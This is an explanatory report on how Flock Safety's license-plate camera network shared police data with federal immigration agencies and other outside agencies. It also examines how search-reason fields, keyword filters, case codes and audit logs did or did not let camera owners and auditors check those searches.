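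Colorado journalists reported in August 2025 that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, could search Flock's cameras itself. Flock at first described this as direct sharing under a pilot program, which made the access sound limited, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. But a log from Boulder, Colorado, that Miller quotes showed at least 118 CBP searches between May 13 and June 13, each covering at least 6,315 networks. It seems unlikely that more than 6,000 agencies and businesses had each accepted a request from CBP.

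An audit of a sample of 12 local police agencies led Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias to accuse Flock of breaking the law. His office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and that its leadership had not known about the pilot, according to the Wednesday Journal, a newspaper in Oak Park, Illinois. Giannoulias ordered Flock to cut off CBP's access, and the company paused its federal pilots nationwide.

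The audit is good evidence that the access existed, but it can't show how common it was. The office would not name the 12 agencies or comment on them while its investigation continued. Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been looking for immigration information. Langley said the pilots, which included Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution.

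Flock told Wyden that during the pilot CBP ran about 200 searches and HSI about 175. The CBP figure is difficult to reconcile with the logs. The Boulder log alone has at least 118 CBP searches in one month, and the Washington researchers found that Border Patrol searches became more frequent after May and peaked in July and August. Even at a constant 118 a month, CBP would have run nearly 400 by August 24. Flock may have counted differently or left out some users.

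Soon afterward, Giannoulias's office found the same problem with a vendor other than Flock. Police in Forest Park, another Chicago suburb, had given CBP access through a Motorola Solutions system, according to the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias audit uncovers Forest Park Police Department sharing license plate reader data*.

### How two police departments found out

Mount Prospect signed up with Flock in March 2023 and made agreements with particular agencies, which promised to follow Illinois law. On June 11, 2025, the secretary of state's office told Mount Prospect's police that officers around the country had searched the village's cameras 262 times with immigration as the stated reason. The department had not known about these searches, according to the Village of Mount Prospect's *Flock LPR Cameras*. The department turned off national lookup and withdrew access from every agency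 outside Illinois.

About 80 other Illinois agencies had made the same mistake. Eterno also said that none of the vehicles had appeared on the village's cameras, according to the Daily Herald's *Mount Prospect chief meeting with legislators amid license-plate reader controversy*. This reduces the harm, but the settings would have let the searchers see any car that had been there.

Flock had automated the written promise that Illinois law requires. Flock says that since January 2024 its software had required out-of-state agencies to attest that they would comply with the Illinois rules before they could reach Illinois data, even through a lookup. If that worked as described, the agencies behind the 262 searches had already promised not to make them. When one officer clicks through the promise once for a whole department, it probably does little to remind a colleague of the rules months later.

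Mountain View, California, tried to set stricter limits than the state. Its policy allowed only agencies approved by the police department to search its data, and about 75 had approval by early 2026. But when the department examined its network log, it found that statewide lookup had been on since the first camera started work in August 2024. More than 250 other California agencies had searched the city's data, roughly 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

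The nationwide access violated state law but lasted only about three months in 2024, when the city had a single camera. The statewide access violated only the city's own policy.

The police had already been auditing the system. They mostly reviewed searches by their own officers, but also checked outside searches at "random intervals" without finding a violation, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). The department didn't explain how those checks missed 250 agencies. The reviewers probably looked at whether each search seemed proper, without checking whether the agency was approved. A San Diego detective's search for a stolen car would seem proper even if San Diego wasn't on the approved list. If half of the logged searches came from unapproved agencies, a random sample of ten would miss them all only about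 once in a thousand tries.

The police shut off statewide lookup on January 5, 2026, and disabled all the cameras on February 2. The chief then recommended ending the contract. Mount Prospect's board renewed its contract for two years.

### Who opened the networks

Flock says its customers decide who can search their data. "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision," Langley wrote in June 2025. Flock Safety's *Statement in response to recent reports* adds that the company never enrolls agencies in automatic sharing and never shares customer data without the customer's knowledge or permission.

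The departments reply that nobody explained the settings. According to Mountain View's report to its city council, no call, meeting or tutorial during the installation presented either lookup as something the police could configure. Eterno said Flock officials had admitted to poor education and communication about national lookup.

Mount Prospect's case supports both sides. Someone in the department did check the box, as Flock would say, and the department did not know what access that gave. A department that buys a system for tracking cars should find out who can use it. But about 80 agencies in one state made the same error, which suggests that the setting was badly explained more than that administrators were careless.

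Mountain View's case is less clear. In January, *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) said that Flock had turned on the nationwide setting. The council report three weeks later was more cautious. It said that one click could turn either lookup on or off, and that Flock could not say how the settings had been enabled because the system kept no such logs when the cameras were installed. Neither the city nor Flock can therefore prove who enabled them. A record of who made each change, and when, would have settled the question.

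Pflugerville, a city near Austin, Texas, is the hardest case for Flock. In August 2026 a resident obtained records showing that, over six months, 459 outside organizations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras. Council member Jonathan Coffman said the city manager had told him that staff had correctly set the system to block statewide and national sharing (FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*). A city spokesperson said Flock had recently disclosed a bug that let the city's records appear in national searches (Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*). If that account is right, Flock shared the city's data without permission, though by accident. The city ended its contract and covered its cameras.

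### Comparing the approved list with the log

An administrator can catch most of these failures with a test that needs no special software. The first step is to list every agency the department has approved, using signed agreements rather than the vendor's screen. The two can differ, as in Pflugerville, which had formal agreements with 83 agencies while Flock's website listed 78 with access.

Next, the administrator exports the network log for several months and lists each agency that appears in it, with the dates of its first and last searches. The administrator needs the full log because summary reports can leave out unauthorized agencies. According to the spokesperson, Flock's monthly dashboard reports to Pflugerville showed only searches by the city's own police and authorized agencies.

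The administrator then compares the lists and finds an explanation for every agency that is in the log but not on the approved list. The current settings are worth recording the same day, including whether each lookup box is checked, because a later change may make a mismatch impossible to explain.

| Department | Approved agencies | Agencies in the network log | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
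| Renton, Washington | In-state agencies only | Border Patrol and police from around the country | National lookup |
| Mount Prospect, Illinois | Agencies with signed agreements | Out-of-state police without agreements | National lookup, which the department had turned on |
| Mountain View, California | About 75 | More than 250 others | Statewide lookup; no record of who turned it on |
| Pflugerville, Texas | 83 | 459 | A bug in Flock's software, by the city's account |

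Some differences will be harmless. An agency may have changed its name, or the log may include searches from before the department withdrew the agency's access. But vendor lists can be wrong. Two sharing reports from Yakima's police, both dated May 19, 2025, differed on whether the Border Patrol and HSI had access. According to the more detailed one, sharing began at 6:03 that evening, yet the department's logs contained Border Patrol searches from earlier dates.

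Few departments seem to have run such a test before someone outside asked. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to give the Washington researchers their network logs, arguing that records they had never reviewed were not public records. Sedro-Woolley said it had never run the reports. Whether or not the legal argument is sound, these replies show that six police departments had not checked who was searching their cameras.

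Like the sharing settings themselves, the test can't catch a search run on someone else's behalf, and it can't detect a borrowed password. In January 2025, someone using an account from the police department in Palos Heights, Illinois, searched Oak Park's cameras 28 times for an "immigration violation". According to the Wednesday Journal, the Palos Heights chief later said that a detective had shared his password with a federal officer, who ran the searches. A second login step, such as a code from an app, would make a shared password harder to use, but Wyden told the Federal Trade Commission that Flock supported this step without requiring it.

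The test also doesn't show that an approved agency should have access. Mountain View's list included the El Cajon police, which California's attorney general had sued for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon officers searched Mountain View's plate data about 7,000 times in a year. Mountain View's police removed El Cajon from the list only after the Voice asked about it.

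The approved list must also be short enough for someone to know which agencies are on it. Atlanta's police share data with nearly 2,000 departments, according to the ACLU of Georgia. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2026) found that police in Round Rock, next to Pflugerville, share even more widely than Pflugerville did and lack written agreements with some of the agencies they give access to. There would be little to compare Round Rock's actual sharing with.

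### What the later changes fixed

The most complete fix was in California, where Flock disabled national lookup for all agencies in March 2025. In June it blocked new direct shares with agencies outside the state and, with customers' consent, revoked existing ones. In an email to its California customers, Flock Safety (2026) admitted that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities, and said that neither agencies nor the company could now turn it on. A California administrator therefore can't break state law by accidentally sharing data with agencies outside the state.

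The fix came more than nine years after the law took effect. It did not change statewide lookup, because the law permits sharing within California. Mountain View's stricter local rule still depended on a checkbox, and the unapproved searches there continued until the following January.

The "Federal" category closed the route that CBP had used. A federal agency can now search a town's cameras under its own name only if the town has shared with it directly, unless the software fails, as it apparently did in Pflugerville. But towns in other states can still be in national lookup. In January 2026, Flock suggested that customers consider temporarily switching from nationwide to statewide lookup after the activist site Have I Been Flocked published their search logs, according to the site's post *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026).

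In *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, on the same site, van Pelt reports that the number of direct shares has risen as state laws have tightened, and suspects that police are building a shadow network to evade those laws. The rise could have an innocent cause, since a department that gives up national lookup will naturally set up direct shares with the agencies it works with most. Direct shares are with named agencies, so an administrator can check them one at a time if there are not too many.

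The new category also does not restrict state and local police who search on behalf of federal agents. In January 2026 officers of the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission ran searches for immigration enforcement across more than 5,000 networks, giving reasons that included "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", according to 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The commission is a state agency, so the software would not have put it in the "Federal" category. A town in national lookup had given it access along with every other participating police agency in the country, and could tell what the commission's officers were doing only from the reasons they entered.

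## Requiring a reason for each search

The Florida wildlife officers gave their real reason. If they had entered "stolen vehicle" instead, the search would have run the same way, and none of the 5,000 network owners would have had grounds to question it.

A reason field is the box or menu where a user states the purpose of a search. The software can compare the entry with a list of permitted or forbidden purposes and refuse the search, but it can't verify that the entry is true. This check therefore directly stops only people who truthfully state a forbidden purpose, usually because they don't know it is forbidden or don't expect anyone to object.

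Shared networks have many such people. A Texas deputy whose own state encourages him to help ICE may not know that Illinois objects. If he does know, he has to lie in writing under his own name to run the search, and he can't later claim that he misunderstood the rules. The lie is more likely to come out if the field requires a specific reason. A reviewer can check "stolen vehicle" against a theft report, but has nothing to check "investigation" against.

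Flock has redesigned the field several times since mid-2025. The dates below come from Langley's August 2026 post and Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026).

| Design | Start | Who has to use it | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Before 2025 | Everyone until December 2025; now optional unless an agency requires it | That the box is not empty |
| Blocked words | June 2025 | Automatic in states whose laws call for it; optional elsewhere since November 2025 | Whether the text contains a listed term |
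| Offense menu | December 2025 | Everyone | That the user picked at least one category |
| Case code | July 2025 | Virginia police; everyone by the end of 2026 | That the user entered a code |
| Offense filter for sharing | Announced August 2026 | Network owners who choose it | Whether the declared offense is on the owner's list |

### What officers typed

The free-text box for reasons accepted almost anything. In a nationwide set of 11.4 million searches over six months, about 14.5 percent gave only the word "investigation" and 22,743 gave only a period, according to Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cited in Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, entered "investigation" alone more than 6,700 times in a year and a half, and "f" 806 times. Its spokesman said that "investigation"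 covers everything from missing people to stolen catalytic converters, and declined to explain the shorter entries because some of the cases were still active.

Most of these were probably ordinary searches by officers in a hurry. After the newspaper asked about nearly 400 searches for which one officer had entered only a period as the reason, Waukesha police gave the officer extra training and did not accuse the officer of misuse. But an officer stalking a former partner could also have entered a period.

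When officers did write more, their entries showed unexpected uses. Waukesha's log included 62 searches connected with evictions. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people as search reasons, often without mentioning any crime. A California department searched in connection with an "immigration protest", according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*.

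Typing a reason takes an honest officer a few seconds, but it is a greater burden on the people he writes about, because it can expose their personal information. Have I Been Flocked described a Houston police entry that contained a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. Flock copied these details to the logs of more than 3,000 agencies.

The same copying allowed one small city's log to reveal a national practice. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 state and national lookups with a possible immigration link. The lookups ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network*. The reasons included "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO", which refers to the ICE division that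 carries out deportations. Entries mentioning ICE appeared under both President Biden and President Trump, but every entry that used the word "immigration" came after Trump took office in January 2025.

Like The Markup's count in California, the figure of 4,000 may include drug or trafficking cases, and it leaves out every immigration search that an officer labeled "investigation".

### The Texas abortion search

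The entry "had an abortion, search for female" was unusually explicit, but it did not show why Texas deputies ran the search, because it described the woman without stating a purpose. In June 2025 Flock Safety published a reply in which Langley backed the sheriff's account. He wrote that deputies looked for the woman as a missing person, that she was never under criminal investigation, and that she turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later.

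Records that EFF later obtained refer to a "death investigation", which contradicts part of this. The deputies may well have had both purposes, fearing for her life and also wondering whether she had committed a crime. A rule that permits one purpose and forbids the other must also establish whether a search made for both is allowed, which a reason field does not do.

Langley also wrote that Flock had audited all searches on its system and found no credible case of police using it to find vulnerable women seeking health care. If the audit relied on stated reasons, it could not support so broad a conclusion, because so many officers gave no useful reason. Congress faced the same problem. 404 Media reported that two House members opened an investigation in August 2025 and asked Flock to list every national search containing "ICE", "CBP" or "abortion". Such a list could give only a minimum count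 of related searches, because it would miss those whose stated reasons left out these terms.

### Searches run for someone else

Many of the Danville entries were searches run on behalf of someone else. A federal agent can ask for one by phone, or by emailing a list of detectives and analysts, any of whom can run the plate and reply to the group. An email at least leaves a record that someone can request later, but Flock's log has no field for the person who wanted the result. Some departments told 404 Media that they had run such searches as "informal" favors.

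Officers have little reason to hide immigration-related searches where they are legal. Florida does not prohibit its police from helping ICE, and the Florida Highway Patrol ran about 250 such searches, according to Reason's *Florida Used a Nationwide Surveillance Camera Network 250 Times* (2025). Comparing states by counting searches labeled as immigration-related is therefore risky, because Florida will look worse than a state whose police run the same searches but enter "inv." as the reason.

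New York's logs suggest that some officers do this. *Flock Favors*, which the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and the civil rights group LatinoJustice PRLDEF released in August 2026, identified searches that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga ran for ICE. Some gave the reason "Immigration (civil/administrative)", so the drivers were not suspected of any crime. In one case police searched a plate under "inv." and later searched it again under "Wanted by ICE".

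That pair of searches is the closest the New York evidence comes to showing what a vague label meant. It suggests that the earlier search was also for ICE, but police could have been investigating the driver for something else and learned only later that ICE wanted him. S.T.O.P. also found suspicious patterns in searches by the State Police, the state's intelligence center and police in Lancaster, but says only that generic labels "may" have hidden immigration searches there.

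A New York ban on formal and informal cooperation with ICE took effect on August 25, 2026, the day the groups released the report. Officers who still want to help ICE now have a much stronger reason to be vague about why they ran a search. If searches labeled as immigration-related disappear from New York's logs, police may have stopped running them or may only have stopped labeling them that way.

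### Blocked words

Flock responded to the Danville revelations with a filter, which it turned on for Illinois on June 12, 2025. If the Texas deputy types "immigration" as his reason, the software excludes Illinois networks from his search. Flock extended the filter to Colorado the same month and to other states over the summer, with separate word lists for immigration and reproductive care. Since November 2025, any agency in the country has been able to turn it on.

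The deputy can get around this by typing "investigation", as the ACLU says officers quickly discovered. ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* reports that one Oregon police department searched 111 times under "investigation" and 20 times under "hehehe" in September 2025. These entries show that the filter accepted meaningless text, but they are not evidence that anyone in Oregon was helping ICE.

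Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of Flock's two promises it is judged against. When it announced the tool, Flock Safety (2025) said it would significantly reduce the risk of "inadvertent misuse", which is reasonable because the filter does stop an officer who doesn't know Illinois law. A week later Langley wrote that it reduced misuse "whether intentional or inadvertent", and the ACLU's evidence counts heavily against that broader claim.

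A blocked search is also a valuable warning of possible misuse, but Flock's platform doesn't "process, store, or log any prohibited queries", according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). If a deputy enters "immigration" as the reason at 2:00, is blocked, and gets through with "investigation" at 2:01, an Illinois police chief can't learn of the first attempt. Flock could easily record the attempt without returning any data, and that record would do more to expose deliberate evasion than the block does to prevent it.

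The filter can also block legitimate searches by officers who give honest reasons. If Langley's account of the Texas search is right, deputies were looking for a woman who might have been badly hurt. Had the filter been on, it would have hidden any sightings of her car in Illinois because the stated reason included the word "abortion."

The filter has also failed when officers gave the true reason for a search. Landes reports in *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards* that Cleveland found 163 immigration-related searches of its cameras between December 28, 2025 and January 27, 2026, weeks after it had activated the filter. The searches came from agencies in Texas and Florida, and the city blamed a Flock error in which the system misclassified fire department drones.

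### The offense menu

Flock told Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who is investigating the company, that the free-text entries were not always specific enough, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). Since December 2025, every search has required an offense type from a menu based on the FBI's crime-reporting categories. Flock's *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) explains that users may pick several types and must type a reason if they pick "Other." The free-text box is otherwise optional, though an agency can require its officers to fill it in.

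The menu prevents most meaningless entries, such as "." or "hehehe", and takes an honest officer almost no time. It also replaces vague entries with claims that someone could check. A deputy who once typed "inv." must now say that the car was stolen or that its driver committed a robbery, and if no such crime exists, he has made a false statement. The ACLU is more critical, describing the menu as a list of acceptable purposes that an officer can choose from whether or not they are accurate. Both descriptions are correct, and the menu is better than free text only if somebody checks the claims.

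Menus also limit what outsiders can discover. A Waukesha deputy preparing an eviction would now have to choose "Other" and explain the search, or choose whichever crime seemed closest. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reported that in the same month Flock also removed free-text reasons from the network logs that camera owners receive.

Whoever writes the menu of search reasons also influences what the system is used for. A screenshot in Flock's own announcement included the option "City Planning/Traffic Analysis". Van Pelt pointed out in *"Official Police Business Only" Now Covers City Planning* that a 2023 version of Flock's contract allowed use only to gather evidence for criminal investigations, while a May 2025 version allows any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose". In a town with the older contract, Flock would have been offering officers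 a purpose that the contract doesn't allow. The town's administrators could remove the option if they noticed it, unless the law required them to keep the full list.

### Case codes and the August 2026 changes

In July 2025, Flock began letting agencies require a case number for searches and made one mandatory in Virginia. In August 2026, it announced that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year. About a week earlier, a Washington Post investigation had counted at least 50 officers accused or convicted of using plate readers to spy on people. Some had frequently run searches without entering details that linked the search to an investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

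Langley said the company had kept the requirement optional because it expected local officials to impose it. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project said there was "no reason" not to have built the requirement into the system from the start. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) notes that Langley has since conceded to the BBC that the ACLU and EFF were right about case numbers.

The code has to come from the department's own records system, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). This is the first of Flock's designs to connect a search to a document outside Flock. A supervisor can open the case and see whether the plate belongs in it. An officer checking on an ex-girlfriend has to invent a number or borrow one from a real case, and either should look wrong to anyone who opens the file. Audit Assistance, Flock's software for flagging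 unusual searches, can also look for a plate that an officer has searched under several case numbers, according to Techlicious (2026).

But requiring a case number is much weaker against searches made on behalf of another agency. A detective who wants to help ICE can open a case called "assist other agency" and enter its number, and his search is then fully documented. The cameras' owner in another state sees a number it can't look up. The requirement enforces the rule that police must have a case, but not the ban on immigration use.

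The requirement adds little work for officers with an open case. It is a greater burden when someone reports a child missing and nobody has written anything down, so Flock will let officers skip the code in an emergency and will flag each such search for an administrator to review. This is sensible, but in some small towns the administrator is the police chief. One chief in Georgia faces stalking charges after allegedly searching his ex-girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. If he had claimed an emergency each time under this system, he would have been responsible for reviewing his own searches.

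The new offense filter for sharing is more precise than blocked words because it compares fixed categories rather than free text. If a village admits outsiders only for stolen cars and violent crimes, the filter blocks the Texas deputy's search under an immigration category but admits the same search under "stolen vehicle". The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* noted that the announcement did not make clear what would stop an officer from lying. The filter also needs a rule for mixed searches, since an officer may pick several offenses at once. If it admits a search when any one offense is permitted, an officer could very easily defeat it by adding a permitted offense.

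The menu applies to every search, but Flock told Hawley in September 2026 that case numbers would become compulsory only by the end of the year. Langley has called the results from agencies that adopted the codes voluntarily "promising", without giving figures. Those agencies were probably already among the more careful ones, so their results may not predict what happens when Flock requires the codes everywhere.

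### How the FBI's searches changed

The FBI's system for searching Section 702 data is one of the few others with both a requirement to give reasons and published figures from before and after the rules changed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, so the FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address.

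Before 2021, the FBI's software included this data in an agent's searches by default. The bureau then changed the default so that agents had to opt in, and required an attorney's approval for batches of more than 100 searches, according to The Hill. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the changes to the summer of 2021. That fall, on the orders of the court that oversees the program, the FBI also began requiring agents to write a case-specific justification before reading the results of a search for an American. Agents could previously pick a ready-made one. The bureau thus moved away from standard reasons, whereas Flock moved toward them in 2025.

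| Year ending in November | Searches for Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.9 million | Opt-in default, attorney approval for batches, written justifications |
| 2022 | About 119,000 | First full year under those rules |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New procedures for dealing with improper searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law: prior sign-off for most searches; near-ban on searches only for evidence of a crime |
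| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from an official report that Newsday (2025) covered, and the figure for 2025 comes from an FBI letter that Nextgov/FCW obtained (*FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026).

The number of searches fell by 96 percent in a single year, but we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the written justifications. The new default probably mattered more, because it removed searches that agents had never consciously decided to run. The 2021 total was also unusually high. By the government's account, about 1.9 million of that year's searches came from efforts to find the victims of foreign hackers. The intelligence agencies attribute the 2024 drop to a combination of legal, technical and policy changes, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency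 report*.

Fewer searches do not necessarily mean fewer improper ones, because a strict rule also discourages agents who have good reasons to search. There is better direct evidence on improper searches for the FBI than for plate readers, because Justice Department lawyers check a portion of the FBI's searches against its rules. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the searches they reviewed. If the same rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 would have broken the rules.

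Even that assumes the count is complete. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown because the FBI failed to track all its searches for Americans as the law required. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found improvement but, having reviewed only one year, would not say the problems were "entirely in the past."

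After the 2024 law passed, FBI leaders at first let only attorneys approve searches for Americans, and compliance improved. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General therefore urged the bureau to study the risks before letting non-attorney supervisors approve them. An approver can ask for the evidence behind a stated reason, which software can't do. EFF wants to go further and require a judge's warrant for plate-reader searches.

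A sergeant could approve an average department's plate-reader searches in advance. The 11.4 million searches that Maass described come to more than 60,000 a day, compared with about 20 a day for the FBI's 7,413, but Flock had more than 5,000 police customers at the time, so the average department ran only about a dozen a day. The harder problem is that the sergeant works for the same sheriff as the deputy who requests the search. If the sheriff wants his office to help ICE, the sergeant will approve the search of the Illinois cameras, and the stated reason will be accurate.

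## Keeping a log that an outsider can check

When the sheriff himself wants a search, only someone outside his office can effectively check it. The village that owns the cameras, a state auditor or a resident can do this only if they can get, read and trust a record of the search.

### One search in two logs

If a Texas deputy searches 5,000 networks, the software adds one row to his department's organization log and one to each of the 5,000 owners' network logs.

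Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* lists the same columns for both logs: a search ID, the user's name and agency, the number of cameras, the period searched, the plate, the reason, the case number, filters such as vehicle make, and the time and type of the search. Two more columns hold any plain-language description the user typed and the outcome of an automated check on it.

Because the rows match, an outsider with both logs can trace a search from either one. On May 23, 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, ran two searches covering a little more than the previous 24 hours and gave "ICE" as the reason. The office's organization log shows that the search covered 89 networks but not whose they were. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found the search in at least ten of the network logs it had obtained elsewhere, those of the Benton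 County sheriff's office and of police in Auburn, Chehalis, Eatonville, Grandview, Lakewood, Mukilteo, Renton, Richland and Wenatchee.

Based on the dates in the center's table, it had logs covering that day from at most 18 other agencies, so ten matches is a high proportion. But the published records leave as many as 79 networks unidentified. The center says the search almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working Act. That is a reasonable inference because ICE mainly enforces immigration law, but ICE also has criminal investigators, and the log does not show what ICE wanted.

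Network logs can reveal an agency's searches even when the agency itself has released nothing. The Puyallup police had not yet answered the center's request when it published its report, but their officers' searches for "USPIS", the Postal Inspection Service, appeared in the logs of Chehalis, Lakewood, Renton and Douglas County. These may have been ordinary mail-theft cases.

### What the logs leave out

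Neither log shows what a search found. To learn whether an outsider located a car, the data's owner has to search the stored reads for the logged plate before they expire. Washington's law now requires agencies to keep logs for two years but to delete most reads within 21 days. An auditor who opens the log after three months can therefore see that someone looked for a car, but usually can't tell whether they found it.

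The logs give counts instead of the networks' names, and even the counts can be wrong. One search in the fall of 2025 appeared to cover more than 257,000 cameras, over twice the number Flock says it has. According to a note in the log, this was due to a bug, and nobody had viewed data from the extra cameras. Van Pelt reports in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* that the column for the number of devices searched then disappeared in February 2026, as it had for a few months a year earlier.

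The logs have no column for the agency that wanted the result, so the center could identify federal requests from the logs only where officers had mentioned them. Kent police typed "HSI assist", and Renton police typed the name of a special agent, whom the center linked to HSI through news reports and court documents.

The logs also omit what happens to a result afterward. *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* (van Pelt, 2026) reports that the FBI's security policy for criminal-justice data requires agencies to log when they share data and under what authority. Washington requires a record of every export, download or sharing of plate data. Software can record a download automatically, but if a detective reads a location out over the phone, only the detective can record it.

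A separate event log covers administrators' actions, such as adding users and granting access to a network. Mountain View had no such record when it tried to find out who had opened its network. The Ventura County Sheriff's Office in California turned off national lookup in June 2023, yet agencies outside the state queried its data about 364,000 times between February 19 and March 19, 2025. The office blames an error by Flock. In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety apologized for such cases but said gaps in its earlier logging made some causes impossible to determine. It says it now permanently logs every change to sharing settings.

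### How Flock cut the logs back

Some agencies post a shortened search log on a public web page that Flock calls a transparency portal. Van Pelt estimates in *The Memory Hole* that fewer than 300 agencies do so, about 5 percent of those active. These logs always included the reason for each search until October 30, 2025, when Thomas announced in *Policy Pulse* (2025) that agencies could publish the reason, the case number, both or neither. Thomas explained that officers often typed sensitive details of active investigations into the reason field.

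Even before that, in June 2024, a Flock employee had emailed the police chief of Ridgecrest, California, about the public log, saying there was "nothing the public can gain from this report". The same email suggested that a department whose officers did not consistently search by case number might have a reason to hide the log. Van Pelt, in *Flock vs. FOIA*, found the same wording in an email sent to Prosser, Washington, nine months later. This was bad advice, because departments with poor records are the ones outsiders most need to check.

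In December 2025 Flock also removed officers' names, the plates searched, vehicle details and free-text reasons from the network logs it gives to the police who own the cameras. According to van Pelt, Flock executive Chris Colwell told customers the aim was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". The searching agency's own organization log kept the names and plates.

Flock had good reason to worry that released logs could compromise investigations. At least four police departments had released unredacted network logs, which exposed other departments' searches as well as their own. The website Have I Been Flocked compiled released logs into a searchable database of more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. A suspect could use it to find out whether police were looking for his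 car. A supervisor at the FBI (2025) warned colleagues by email that suspects might then retaliate against officers or witnesses. The evidence for the danger of retaliation is weaker. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague as Permissible* found that a Houston-area police intelligence center had issued a similar warning without evidence that anyone had retaliated.

But both dangers came from public releases, and Flock could have dealt with them by removing names and plates only from the files that agencies export for the public. Removing them from the owners' copies also took away the owners' main way to check a search. If the Yakima search ran today, Renton's police would see the agency, the time, an offense category and perhaps a case number, but not the word "ICE". They also could no longer see that one officer had searched for the same woman's car forty times.

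To learn more, the owner has to contact the searching agency and quote the search ID. According to an estimate on Have I Been Flocked, a small Virginia town in national lookup would have to review around 150,000 outside searches a week. Checking even 1 percent of them would take 1,500 calls or emails a week, and the person answering would often work for the department under suspicion.

The change also seems to conflict with Langley's assurance in June 2025 that Flock preserved each search and its reason "permanently in the audit trail of every agency" whose cameras the search covered. Van Pelt published rows from 2024 in which the names, plates and filters now read "redacted", so the change apparently affected old entries too.

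Public releases have also made the surviving records less useful. The Houston-area center advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" about why they were searching. Vague reasons help keep suspects from learning about an investigation, but they also hide forbidden searches from auditors.

### Whether published entries change

In *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, Van Pelt (2026) makes the more serious allegation that rows in the public logs change after publication. The evidence comes from repeated downloads of the logs of two Iowa suburbs, West Des Moines and Johnston. Each log covers a rolling 30 days, so two downloads a day apart should have 29 days of identical rows. Of the rows that should have matched, between 2.6 and 7.1 percent differed from one download to the next in West Des Moines, and between 3.9 and 8.2 percent differed in Johnston.

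The West Des Moines log downloaded on March 23, 2026, included a search at 8:37 p.m. on March 4 with the reason "invest". The next day's download no longer had that row, but it had a new one with a different ID, the same reason and a time of 8:26 p.m.

The rows Van Pelt prints are good evidence that the published log is unstable, but much weaker evidence of tampering. Seven rows disappeared between those two downloads and seven new ones appeared, each new row in the same clock hour as one that disappeared. This would be an odd way to hide a search, but we would expect it if the export published one search from each hour, perhaps one per officer, and did not always pick the same one. Some rows also came back in later downloads, which fits that explanation. Van Pelt suggests another innocent cause, that the export draws on several copies of the database and some are not always available.

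If the hourly explanation is right, the public log is still flawed because it omits repeated searches. An officer who looked up a former partner five times in an hour might appear in it only once.

Flock does not appear to have answered the allegation directly. In 2026 a company representative told FOX6, for *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*, that Flock had built "an immutable audit log" into the system from the first day. That could be true of the master record even if the public export is faulty. Van Pelt also saw entries disappear from older network logs, but had too little overlapping data to confirm the pattern there.

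### Getting the log, and the cost of releasing it

The six Washington cities withheld their network logs on the grounds that nobody there had reviewed or run the reports. That argument gives departments a reason never to check their own systems.

Prosser's outside lawyers took a similar position, but without much confidence. In emails that van Pelt published, one lawyer wrote that the logs were "not a record yet" but that "we're on thin ice". The other reminded city staff that a city that loses a public-records case has to pay the requester's legal fees, and asked whether they were sure they wanted to keep the cameras on. Prosser turned them off two months later, in January 2026.

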